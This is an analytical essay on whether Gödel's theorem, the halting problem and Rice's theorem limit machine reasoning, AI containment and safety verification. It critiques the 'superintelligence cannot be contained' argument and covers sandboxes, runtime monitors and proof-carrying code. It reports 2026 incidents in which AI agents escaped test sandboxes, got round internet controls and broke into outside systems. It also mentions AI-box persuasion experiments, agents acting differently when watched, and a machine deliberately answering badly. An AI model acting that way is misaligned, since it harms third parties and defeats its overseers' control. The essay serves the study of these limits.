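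Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness and to other tasks, such as planning and checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. One version has a time limit, so it does not depend on machines that can run forever. For any limit, some program does not finish within it, and anyone who trusts A can prove this briefly, but A needs almost the whole time to reach an answer. In another version, A may give probabilities that are off by up to 25 percentage points. If A always finishes, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which A must say "don't know".

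People do not satisfy these definitions either. Suppose Alice is a mathematician who never gives a wrong answer, and her colleague Bob trusts her. A program asks Alice whether it will stop. If she says yes, it loops forever, and if she says anything else, it stops. Alice has to say "don't know", while Bob can prove that the program will stop. By the definition above, Alice is not a human-level reasoner, although she is human and never wrong. The theorem covers only systems that a program can run, so it would apply to Alice directly only if a computer could simulate her, but the reasoning is the same. Ordinary people and today's AI systems avoid the problem by not being accurate.

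Bob's proof also depends on his trust in A's accuracy. If A were not accurate, it might answer that g will stop, and g would then loop forever while Bob was still sure he had proved that it stops. He has proved only that g stops if A is accurate. This is Putnam's point again, and A might be able to prove the same conditional if the definitions let it answer with anything besides a verdict. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could do everything Bob does. The theorem therefore distinguishes A from those who trust it, whether they are people or machines.

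Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also point out that training an improved system to handle g would not escape the theorem, because there would be a new program that the improved system could not handle. In practice, this might matter when an AI system has to check software that consults that same system. That could well happen, but somebody else could do the checking.

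### What machines can prove in practice

Few people who doubt that machines can do original mathematics do so because of Gödel sentences. Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. He was more impressed by how mathematicians work. A machine in the logician's sense might look for a proof by generating every possible proof in turn until one ended with the right statement. Mathematicians instead use rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, and check the proof only after they have found it. Feferman thought machines could not have the understanding this requires.

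Penrose agrees that the ideas behind a proof matter far more than its symbols. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a system can prove, not how anyone finds the proofs. To learn whether machines can find them, we have to look at what machines do.

The record changed quickly in 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best AI system scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to measure progress.

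These problems have known answers, so solving them is not the same as discovering something new. But on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs for the proof assistant Lean. Independent mathematicians have not yet confirmed the results, and OpenAI warns that those without formal proofs could contain errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. But if a reasonable share of the manuscripts are correct, it will be very hard to maintain that machines cannot do creative mathematics.

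None of this refutes Lucas, who claimed only that each machine fails on its own Gödel sentence, which FrontierMath does not test. The record is harder to reconcile with Penrose's expectation that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer's lack of understanding, though he could reply that no one has asked the right questions yet.

A finite record could not prove Penrose right, either. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could reproduce it all. Penrose replied that such a program would need an absurdly large table of stored answers, which somebody with real understanding would have to prepare. He added that, by Maudlin's reasoning, no observation could ever support a theory in physics. This is a fair reply, but it implies that finite evidence can also count against a theory of the mind such as Penrose's.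 Such evidence could include a system solving a problem nobody had solved before, since it would not be looking up the answer in a table.

Feferman notes that logicians can formalise most everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems. If people do have an ability that goes beyond every machine, they hardly ever need it in their published work. So even a machine whose proofs are all in a formal system, as every proof that Lean accepts is, could outperform mathematicians at almost everything they do, whichever half of Gödel's disjunction is true.

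## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

The best-known argument from the halting problem to AI safety is that no program could reliably prevent a superintelligence from harming people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). A revised version, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in January 2021, attracted a lot of press attention.

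The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence. People could limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. They could also try to influence its goals, for example by programming ethical principles into it. Bostrom discussed the weaknesses of each method, while Alfonseca and colleagues looked for a limit that would apply to any method, however clever.

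### The proof

Let R be the program of an AI system and D its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, divide containment into two tasks:

- Harm(R, D) answers "yes" if running R on D will harm humans, and "no" otherwise.
- Control(R, D) asks Harm for its answer, then blocks the run if the answer is "yes" and allows it if the answer is "no".

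Harm has to finish and be right for every program and every input. To show that this is impossible, the paper introduces a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a description of any Turing machine T, together with an input I for that machine. HaltHarm has only two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms humans and takes a finite time.

Running T cannot hurt anybody, because a Turing machine only writes symbols on its own tape. HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans() only if T halts on I, so it harms humans if and only if T halts on I. If Harm existed, running it on HaltHarm would tell us whether T halts on I. This would work for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist, which is the paper's Theorem 1. Control cannot exist either, because we could work out Harm's output by checking whether Control blocked the run.

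For example, T could search for an even number that is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. HaltHarm would then be harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false, so Harm would have to settle this open problem.

The paper also claims that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program's run in isolation. The proof does not use this claim, and it is false for many programs. If a program contains no instruction for sending anything to the outside world, reading its code is enough to see this, without running or simulating it.

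### What the definition of containment demands

The conclusion depends heavily on how the paper defines "containable". A superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy "prevents its acting on the external world when there is a reason to predict" that running R on D will harm humans, "and allows it otherwise". The strategy must therefore stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one.

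The task is impossible because it requires allowing every harmless run. Any sensible person asked to run HaltHarm with a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would refuse, without needing to know whether the conjecture is true. But if it is true, the search never ends and the run would have been harmless, so the refusal counts as a failure of containment under the paper's definition.

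| Strategy | Stops every harmful run? | Allows every harmless run? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every run | yes | no |
| Cut every output channel | yes | no |
| Allow only runs that someone has proved harmless | yes | no |
| Allow every run | no | yes |

Most people would call a building secure if it kept out thieves, even if it sometimes turned away an honest visitor. A definition similar to the one used for containment would also require the building to admit every honest visitor, and nobody could secure a building by that standard.

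The theorem also no longer applies if every output channel is cut, because HarmHumans() can then do nothing. Cutting every channel may be hard in practice, since a person who reads the machine's messages is also a channel. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as showing that an AI that only answers questions could manipulate the person asking them. This difficulty concerns people and equipment, and it would be just as serious if the halting problem were decidable.

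Alfonseca and colleagues describe isolating the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object that people would then "forgo the enormous potential benefits", but they do not claim that isolation would fail to prevent harm. In the journal version, they ask readers to suppose that people can already "perfectly contain a superintelligent AI" while experts test it, and then ask whether the experts could verify that it is harmless before releasing it. They therefore assume containment in the everyday sense, and their proof concerns the decision to release the machine.

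The journal version also adds a remark to the preprint's argument: since no procedure is always right, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" even in the best case. A checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about some runs, but all of its mistakes could be refusals of harmless runs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people must accept even a tiny rate of disasters.

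### From all programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about all programs, most of which have nothing to do with AI. To connect it with superintelligence, the paper makes an assumption, numbered Assumption 2, which is the bridge premise of the argument. It has three parts:

- The AI's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, which is a single machine that can run any other from a description of it.
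- The AI's possible inputs include every input that a universal machine could receive.
- The AI's programming language contains an explicit instruction that harms humans.

The paper justifies this on the grounds that the program and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex". It then concludes in Corollary 3 that the "containment problem is incomputable", which it explains as meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance.

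Assumption 2 doesn't require intelligence. If we ignore the limits of its memory, a laptop with a programming language and an internet connection satisfies it, since people can do harm over the internet. So whatever the argument proves about a superintelligence, it also proves about the laptop. The laptop's owner can prevent it from doing harm by turning off the wifi or taking out the battery, so the argument can't show that nobody could prevent a superintelligence from doing harm.

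Being able to run any program is also not enough for the proof. HaltHarm harms people if and only if a computation halts, and the proof requires a machine that will do this for any computation it is given. Suppose a stranger gives a mathematician the description of a Turing machine and asks her to rob a bank if the machine ever halts. Given enough time, she could simulate the machine with pencil and paper. But we can easily predict that she will not rob the bank whether or not the machine halts, even though it may be impossible to predict which will happen.

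A superintelligence could be like the mathematician. It could satisfy all of Assumption 2 and still never use the harmful instruction, in which case the correct answer from Harm would be "no" for every input. It would be very hard to find out whether a particular AI is like this, but Theorem 1 does not show that it is impossible. But an AI that carried out every instruction in its input would behave exactly like HaltHarm if given HaltHarm's two steps. The theorem therefore does apply to a perfectly obedient machine that can do harm and takes orders from anyone.

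### The reply from Cambridge

CSER published its response in February 2021, because many popular summaries had presented the paper as showing that no complex AI system can be free of unintended consequences. If that were right, CSER wrote, people would have to take resources away from formal verification and AI safety research. It raised two objections to the argument.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs and engineers judge particular ones, but this objection has limited force because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. Somebody who understood both of its steps perfectly would still have no procedure for telling which inputs make it harmful. An AI system is likewise a single program, but it takes in input from the world over months or years, and nobody can examine all of that in advance. To judge the system, people would have to judge it on every input it might receive, which can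 also be undecidable for one fixed universal machine that can do harm.

CSER's other objection is therefore the important one: engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also doubts that a system that kept running arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent.

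Companies have not followed this advice very closely. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) now routinely write and run programs. But the theorem also wouldn't apply under a much milder restriction. Some companies run almost any code that strangers submit through a website, but they run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. They don't need to predict what the code will compute. If the sandbox has no network connection, no program inside it will send an email, even if nobody can analyse the program.

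This guarantee depends on the sandbox, which may have flaws. But the engineers only have to be right about one fixed piece of software that they designed, not about every program that could run inside it. CSER makes the related point that programmers can write code to be easier to verify. People have much less control over the inner workings of a trained neural network, but they can still choose which of its instructions the surrounding software will carry out.

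### Would a restricted superintelligence be useful?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply in 2016. They accept that formal verification works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those for train scheduling, but say that this approach cannot help contain a superintelligence. They argue that the machines that interest Bostrom are written in languages that can express any program, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as their input. They think the machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

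The point about languages is weak, because programmers can write predictable programs in a language that also allows unpredictable ones. They write almost all ordinary software, including software they have proved correct, in languages that can express any program. CSER gives the example of an operating system.

Even a machine with powerful sensors might be contained, because people could still limit its outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow an AI to answer only yes or no. A less severe restriction would let it produce only mathematical proofs, and let people see only which theorems a proof assistant had accepted. Mathematicians would find such a machine very valuable, even though nobody could predict which theorems it would prove.

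But it could not organise a vaccination campaign. It would need to send messages, spend money and respond to events, and it would be much harder to say in advance which of its actions are harmless. The argument about usefulness is strongest for AI agents of this kind, which companies have strong reasons to build. So Alfonseca and colleagues may well be right that people will not accept the restrictions that would make a superintelligence safe. But this is a prediction about what people will be willing to give up, so the evidence for it has to come from economics and politics.

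They also admit that their theorem does not settle how safe a superintelligence would be in practice. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and "nothing has happened". They say it is not obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, partly because programs that learn are harder to predict. They add that "computability theory cannot answer this question". They claim only that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all.

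Although Yampolskiy is a leading advocate of the view that people cannot control advanced AI, he writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove the containment problem unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs". He has other reasons for pessimism, including a view among researchers that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined for long.

### How the claim grew

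The preprint's abstract says that containment is impossible in principle, which the journal version changed to "total containment". This is more accurate, since "total" at least hints at the strict definition. But the preprint's abstract also calls the simulations needed for strict containment "theoretically (and practically) infeasible", and the journal version changed "infeasible" to "impossible". The proof does not support the word "practically" in either version.

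Most of the exaggeration came later, in a press release that the Max Planck Society published on 11 January 2021 under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Its first few paragraphs said the researchers had shown that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", which nobody had proved. Further down, it gave the much more careful claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

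The press release also quoted co-author Iyad Rahwan, who said that an algorithm for commanding an AI not to destroy the world might accidentally halt its own operations. In that case, "you would not know whether the containment algorithm is still analyzing the threat" or had stopped in order to contain the AI, and this would make the algorithm unusable. But in the paper's design, Control allows the AI to run only after Harm has returned "no", so if Harm never returns an answer, the AI never starts. The algorithm may well be unusable, but this failure would not let the AI do harm.

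The next day, The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) repeated both Rahwan's explanation and the phrase "fundamentally impossible". ScienceAlert's answer to whether people could control a superintelligence was "Almost definitely not", but it gave a different reason, which was that people could not simulate a mind they were unable to comprehend. That may be a reasonable worry, but the theorem is not about incomprehensible minds, since HaltHarm is two steps long and anyone can understand it. ScienceAlert also reported that the study had rejected cutting the AI off from networks, when the study's only objection was that this would make the AI less useful.

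The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the story, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021). The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. The summary attributes the warning to "multiple studies", although the press release described only one, and says that the calculations highlight "a credible future hazard".

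Alfonseca was more careful in some interviews than in others. He told Motherboard, which covered the preprint, that he believed nobody could be sure a superintelligent AI would never harm people, if one were ever built. This goes beyond the theorem. In Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), he said that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", which is much closer to what the paper proves. He also asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. Humans can't be, but societies still rely on laws, locks and supervision.

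### Judging actions one at a time

Researchers have also applied the result too broadly. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that monitoring AI systems while they operate cannot reliably detect harm. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that if a system is expressive enough, no procedure can always decide "at runtime whether an action will cause harm". But Theorem 1 is about predicting, before a run begins, whether anything the program ever does will cause harm. Examining each action as it comes up is a different task and can be much easier.

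A monitor can prevent HaltHarm from doing any harm without determining in advance whether T will halt. It does nothing while T is running, and if T stops, it blocks HaltHarm's next instruction, HarmHumans(). If T runs forever, the monitor never intervenes, so it never interferes with a harmless run. Under a literal reading of the paper's definition, this monitor contains HaltHarm.

Real harm is harder to recognise. An email can be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it, and a monitor may have to judge it within a second. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, for example if a monitor switches off an AI while it is landing an aeroplane.

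Undecidability can also return if the AI can start any program on another computer that can do harm. To judge that action correctly in every case, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do. So Großmann's claim is true of a monitor that must judge every such action without ever allowing a harmful one or blocking a harmless one. But a monitor that is allowed to block some harmless actions could refuse all of these, or the operators could put a second monitor on the other computer.

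The experiments Großmann cites are better evidence for his conclusion. In one, programs for detecting malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context. In another, monitoring became less reliable when the agents knew they were being observed. Monitoring is more likely to fail for reasons like these than because of the halting problem.

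### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, two leading companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, which provides some evidence about how isolation fails. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

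OpenAI gives several causes for the incident. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in shared software and communicated through unauthorised channels. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. The break-in was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, an imperfect monitor that it already had would have been good enough in this case.

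Fortune (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet. Anthropic says the models had received their usual safety training but were running without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), described the tests as misconfigured.

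Outside experts also blamed engineering and carelessness. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said the sandbox was clearly insufficient and that OpenAI should have run the tests on machines completely disconnected from the internet. Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy".

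None of these causes depends on undecidability. The hole was in one particular piece of software, and somebody could have found it or made sure that it led nowhere. That is true even if, as a defender of the theorem could argue, no procedure finds every flaw in every program, so some sandbox will always have a hole that its designers missed. The incidents do support the more practical worry that people will loosen the controls on a capable system when the controls interfere with something they want, in this case an accurate measurement. Disconnecting the machines would very probably have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not have counted as containment by Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, because it would have blocked harmless traffic along with the harmful.

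## Does Rice's theorem prevent us from verifying that an AI system is safe?

Verifying an AI system means proving that it meets a stated specification, such as never sending a message without permission. The containment proof was about one question, whether a program will harm people. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, applies to almost any question about what programs output, so people cite it as showing that nobody can verify anything important about an advanced AI.

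### What the theorem covers

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which inputs a program answers and what answers it gives. "Answers 'yes' to at least one input" is a semantic property. "Has at most 100 states" is not, because adding useless states to a Turing machine doesn't change its answers. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

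The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Take the property "answers 'yes' to at least one input", and suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program has it. Given any program T and input I, write a new program M that does two things with whatever input it receives:

1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Answer "yes".

If T halts on I, M outputs "yes" on every input and so has the property. If T runs forever, M never outputs an answer and so lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether T halts on I, so no such checker exists.

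The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we choose a program Q that has it and change the second step of M to "run Q on the input and give its answer". M then behaves like Q if T halts, and like a program that never answers if T runs forever, so M has the property exactly when T halts. If a program that never answers has the property, we choose a Q that lacks it, and M has the property exactly when T runs forever.

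When T halts, M gives the same answers as Q, but its code is different and it takes longer because it runs T first. This is why the theorem is limited to semantic properties. If Q has 90 states, M might have 5,000, but counting them would not reveal whether T halts, because M has the same number either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the condition that the property must concern what the machine computes. Their 2016 preprint presents Rice's theorem as the claim that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable, and gives "display superintelligence" as an example. They conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". But having at most 100 states is also a non-trivial property, and anyone can check it by counting. The journal version repeats the omission, and so does CSER's reply to the paper.

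### Running time and internal steps

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that their conclusion does not follow, because intelligence may not be a semantic property. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers might be just as impressive, but people would probably consider it less intelligent. He thinks speed matters to morality too, because a self-driving bus with less than a second to avoid a crash has to choose quickly as well as correctly.

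On containment, Fox is concerned with what happens during the computation. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, even though it is not in the output. Real computers have similar leaks, since an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. If containment must rule out such leaks, it depends on how the machine reaches its answers, and Rice's theorem does not apply.

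Fox is right about the theorem. But a property that isn't semantic can still be undecidable, as he also points out.

| Property of a Turing machine | Semantic? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Has at most 100 states | no | yes |
| Halts within 100 steps on every input | no | yes |
| Writes a given symbol at some point, starting from a blank tape | no | no |
| Answers "yes" to at least one input | yes | no |

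The second property is decidable because a machine can read at most 100 cells in 100 steps, so a checker only has to try a finite number of inputs. The third is essentially Turing's question about printing. This property isn't semantic, because a machine can erase the symbol before it produces its output.

Containment in Fox's sense is undecidable too. HaltHarm, the program in the containment proof, could be changed to run T on I without revealing the secret, and then write the secret on its tape instead of harming people. It would then leak the secret if and only if T halted on I. Fox's objection also does not affect the original containment proof, which is a direct reduction from the halting problem and does not use Rice's theorem.

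Fox concedes that containment may well be undecidable, but he gives a weaker reason. He cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people to release him three times out of five. These experiments are evidence that people are easy to persuade, but they have no bearing on whether a decision procedure exists.

Whether intelligence is decidable depends on how strict the definition is. If an intelligent machine must answer well on inputs of every length, we can use the halting problem again to show that intelligence is undecidable. We change an intelligent program so that, on an input of n characters, it first runs T for n steps. The program then answers with nonsense if T has halted, and otherwise answers as before. The new program is a little slower, but it answers well on every input if and only if T never halts.

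A more practical definition might cover only questions of up to 10,000 characters, with a fixed time limit for each. Whether a machine meets that definition is decidable in principle, provided we can grade the answers, because a checker could ask every such question. In practice, examiners would ask a sample. If a superintelligent machine does arrive unnoticed, Rice's theorem will probably not be the reason, and it is more likely that the machine deliberately answered badly.

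### Safe, unsafe or unknown

Practical verifiers work within the limit set by Rice's theorem by allowing a third answer, "unknown". Suppose a verifier always finishes and is right whenever it returns "safe" or "unsafe". If safety is a non-trivial semantic property, the theorem implies that the verifier must return "unknown" for some programs, but not that any particular program is one of them. Anyone who proves a program safe can add it to a list of programs that the verifier approves, although the verifier will still return "unknown" for infinitely many others.

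A sound verifier never approves an unsafe program, though it may fail to approve some safe ones. Rice's theorem does not rule out sound verifiers. It implies only that people who rely on one will have to do without some safe programs.

This limitation may matter little if people can choose which program to run. An engineer who gets the answer "unknown" can simplify the program until the verifier approves it. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine that already existed, but that fortunately this is not the task. Fox worries that it is becoming the task, because many modern AI systems are black boxes whose workings nobody understands. Developers can't easily rewrite a trained network to suit a verifier, though they can rewrite the ordinary software around it.

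### A kernel, a checker and a proof

Software engineers already use verification in this limited way. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls memory and access to the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used a proof assistant to show that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a formal specification requires. It follows that the kernel never crashes and always finishes handling each request, as long as the hardware works as described.

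Later proofs established that seL4 prevents a program from changing data it has no permission to change. The proofs cover every program that runs on seL4, including programs whose behaviour nobody could predict. The kernel blocks all unauthorised requests, even harmless ones. It does not stop a program from misusing the permissions it has.

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. Before such a program runs, a checker follows the paths it could take and accepts it only if it can establish that the program will finish and will stay within the memory it is allowed to use. The checker rejects many harmless programs, including some that are too complicated for it to analyse. For years it rejected every program with a loop. Programmers tolerate this because they can usually rewrite their code to pass.

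The eBPF checker is intended to be sound, but security researchers have found bugs in it that let dangerous programs through. It also checks only memory use and a few other technical matters, so a filter that discarded every incoming message would pass, even though it would cut the computer off from the network.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the user's safety policy, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier may need great ingenuity to find a proof, but checking it is mechanical. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, which could even be a hostile superintelligence, because the program obeys the policy if the proof is valid and the checker works. The checker rejects any program without a valid proof, including safe programs whose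 suppliers could not find one.

### Yampolskiy and Gumbau on unverifiability

Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents, according to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). One of Yampolskiy's concerns is that if we need a verifier to trust a program, we seem to need a second verifier to trust the first, and so on.

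Mathematicians face the same regress when they check a proof. They can stop it at a proof checker small enough for many people to inspect, and they can run the proof through several checkers written by different teams. This leaves a little doubt, but the doubt applies to all of mathematics, including the proof of Rice's theorem, so it is no more a reason to give up on verifying software than to give up on the theorem.

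Gumbau Mezquita tries to make unverifiability precise. His first theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". "Completely" means approving every safe system, and "tractably" means doing so in a reasonable time. The theorem is compatible with what eBPF and proof-carrying code achieve, because neither approves every safe program. He accepts that such methods are possible but describes them as sacrifices. For example, proof-carrying code would prevent an AI from taking a safe action if the safety proof was too complex for the checker.

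He argues that Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule out a verifier that has to cover unlimited inputs. If the verifier covers only finite systems, he says, a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot prevents it from giving a universal guarantee.

The part about Gödel contains a mistake. Gumbau Mezquita presents a dilemma about the logic a verifier would use for its proofs. First-order logic, which can make statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers, has a complete set of proof rules, but he says it is too weak and "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic). Second-order logic can also make statements about all sets of numbers and can describe the whole numbers uniquely, but it has no complete set of proof rules.

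Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory. Its axioms are written in the language of first-order logic and include a separate induction axiom for each property that this language can express. Without any axioms, first-order logic proves nothing specific about numbers, but nobody would try to verify a program without axioms. The axioms of Peano arithmetic do not describe the whole numbers uniquely, because they also fit structures with additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. This doesn't make proofs in Peano arithmetic any less reliable, since whatever follows from the axioms holds for the ordinary numbers too.

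The mistake does not affect his conclusion that any sound formal system will fail to prove the safety of some safe programs. For example, a program could launch a missile if the 748-state machine mentioned earlier ever halts, which would happen only if the standard axioms of set theory were inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but a verifier that relied on them would have to return "unknown". Failing to verify this program would matter little, because there is no good reason to build it.

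Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with some relations among them, such as a group of people and who is a parent of whom. For any program, we can write a first-order sentence describing a complete record of a run that ends with the program halting. The sentence is true of some finite structure exactly when the program halts, because only then is there a finite record of such a run. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether some finite structure makes it true. Nor can any procedure list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

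Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify a safety property "across all possible finite hardware configurations". But he concedes that certifying a single fixed finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, though the search may take far too long in practice. An AI system runs on particular hardware, so this is the case most people would want to verify. He replies that an AGI may keep modifying itself and would then need a guarantee for whatever it becomes next, which raises separate questions.

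Even a guarantee for finite systems of every size is often possible. Computer scientists have used induction to prove that certain sorting programs work on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows only that no single method works for every property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no universal guarantee is possible for the property we care about, which is the first of the five misreadings.

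### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In April 2026 Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposed a limit that applies even to single actions. Hasan encodes each action as a record x, which consists of the AI's input, its output and the policy that the output has to obey. The complexity of the record, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and every sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

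x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of a statement of this form, and print the record that the statement was about. The program would need only the rules of the formal system, the search instructions and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the rules and instructions took 10,000 bits, the program would be about 10,020 bits long. But it would print a record that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. A sound system cannot prove something false, so no such proof exists. Gregory Chaitin published the main idea in 1974.

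Hasan then concludes that no formal verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity. This does not follow. The theorem is about the combined statement that a record complies and is complex. The system cannot prove that the record is complex, but it may still be able to prove that the record complies.

For example, suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 kilometres an hour, and the record contains a detailed camera image and the speed the AI chose. The image may make the record extremely complex, but a verifier only has to read the speed, so it can certify every compliant record. The example also fits Hasan's assumption that a substantial share of all possible records are compliant, as long as the encoding allows enough speeds below the limit.

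Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each action, as in proof-carrying code. This is sensible advice, but it would not help if Hasan's conclusion were correct, because the AI could not attach a proof that an action complied if the formal system contained no such proof.

### Building AI from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems for alignment, and suggest designing systems that people can check. They call a system aligned if every output satisfies a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or disapproves. Engineers would start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. This could produce infinitely many different systems, all aligned.

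Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. An AI agent that runs a network in a loop might run forever, so they suggest adding a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. They write that once halting is guaranteed, other properties such as alignment become decidable.

Alignment can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Consider a program that takes a whole number n as input and runs a Turing machine T on a fixed input I for n steps. It gives an answer the judge would reject if T has halted by then, and an acceptable answer otherwise. This program halts on every input, but all its answers are acceptable if and only if T never halts on I. No procedure can decide alignment for all programs of this kind, because it would also solve the halting problem.

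Alignment is decidable in their main example because the inputs have a fixed length. Inputs of L bits give 2<sup>L</sup> cases, and a checker could in principle run the network on each one and have the judge evaluate the result. Alignment would also be decidable if a counter limited the program to the same number of steps on every input, because the program could then read only a limited amount of input. Checking every case would usually be impractical, since inputs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message, give around 10<sup>301</sup> cases.

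Gumbau Mezquita objects that if AI is restricted to finite systems that halt, people can verify only one system at a time. But Melo and colleagues want to build particular systems, so they do not need a method that works for every system.

Developers can also use a much easier method, which doesn't require verifying the network. A judge checks each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects the output, the system gives a default answer that the judge accepts. Everything the system outputs then satisfies the judge, however the network works inside. This method requires a safe default. A chatbot can decline to reply, but a car travelling at speed may have no safe default. The judge may also approve each step of a plan even though the steps are dangerous in combination, such as buying the ingredients of a bomb in different shops.

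Melo and colleagues admit that a system that halts need not be aligned. They also admit that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, which has nothing to do with halting.

### Specifying harm and modelling the world

The most prominent proposal for provably safe AI is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or other strong evidence that the AI meets the specification in the model. Rice's theorem is relevant only to the verifier, and engineers already know how to work with verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". The world model and the specification are much harder problems for a system that acts freely in the world.

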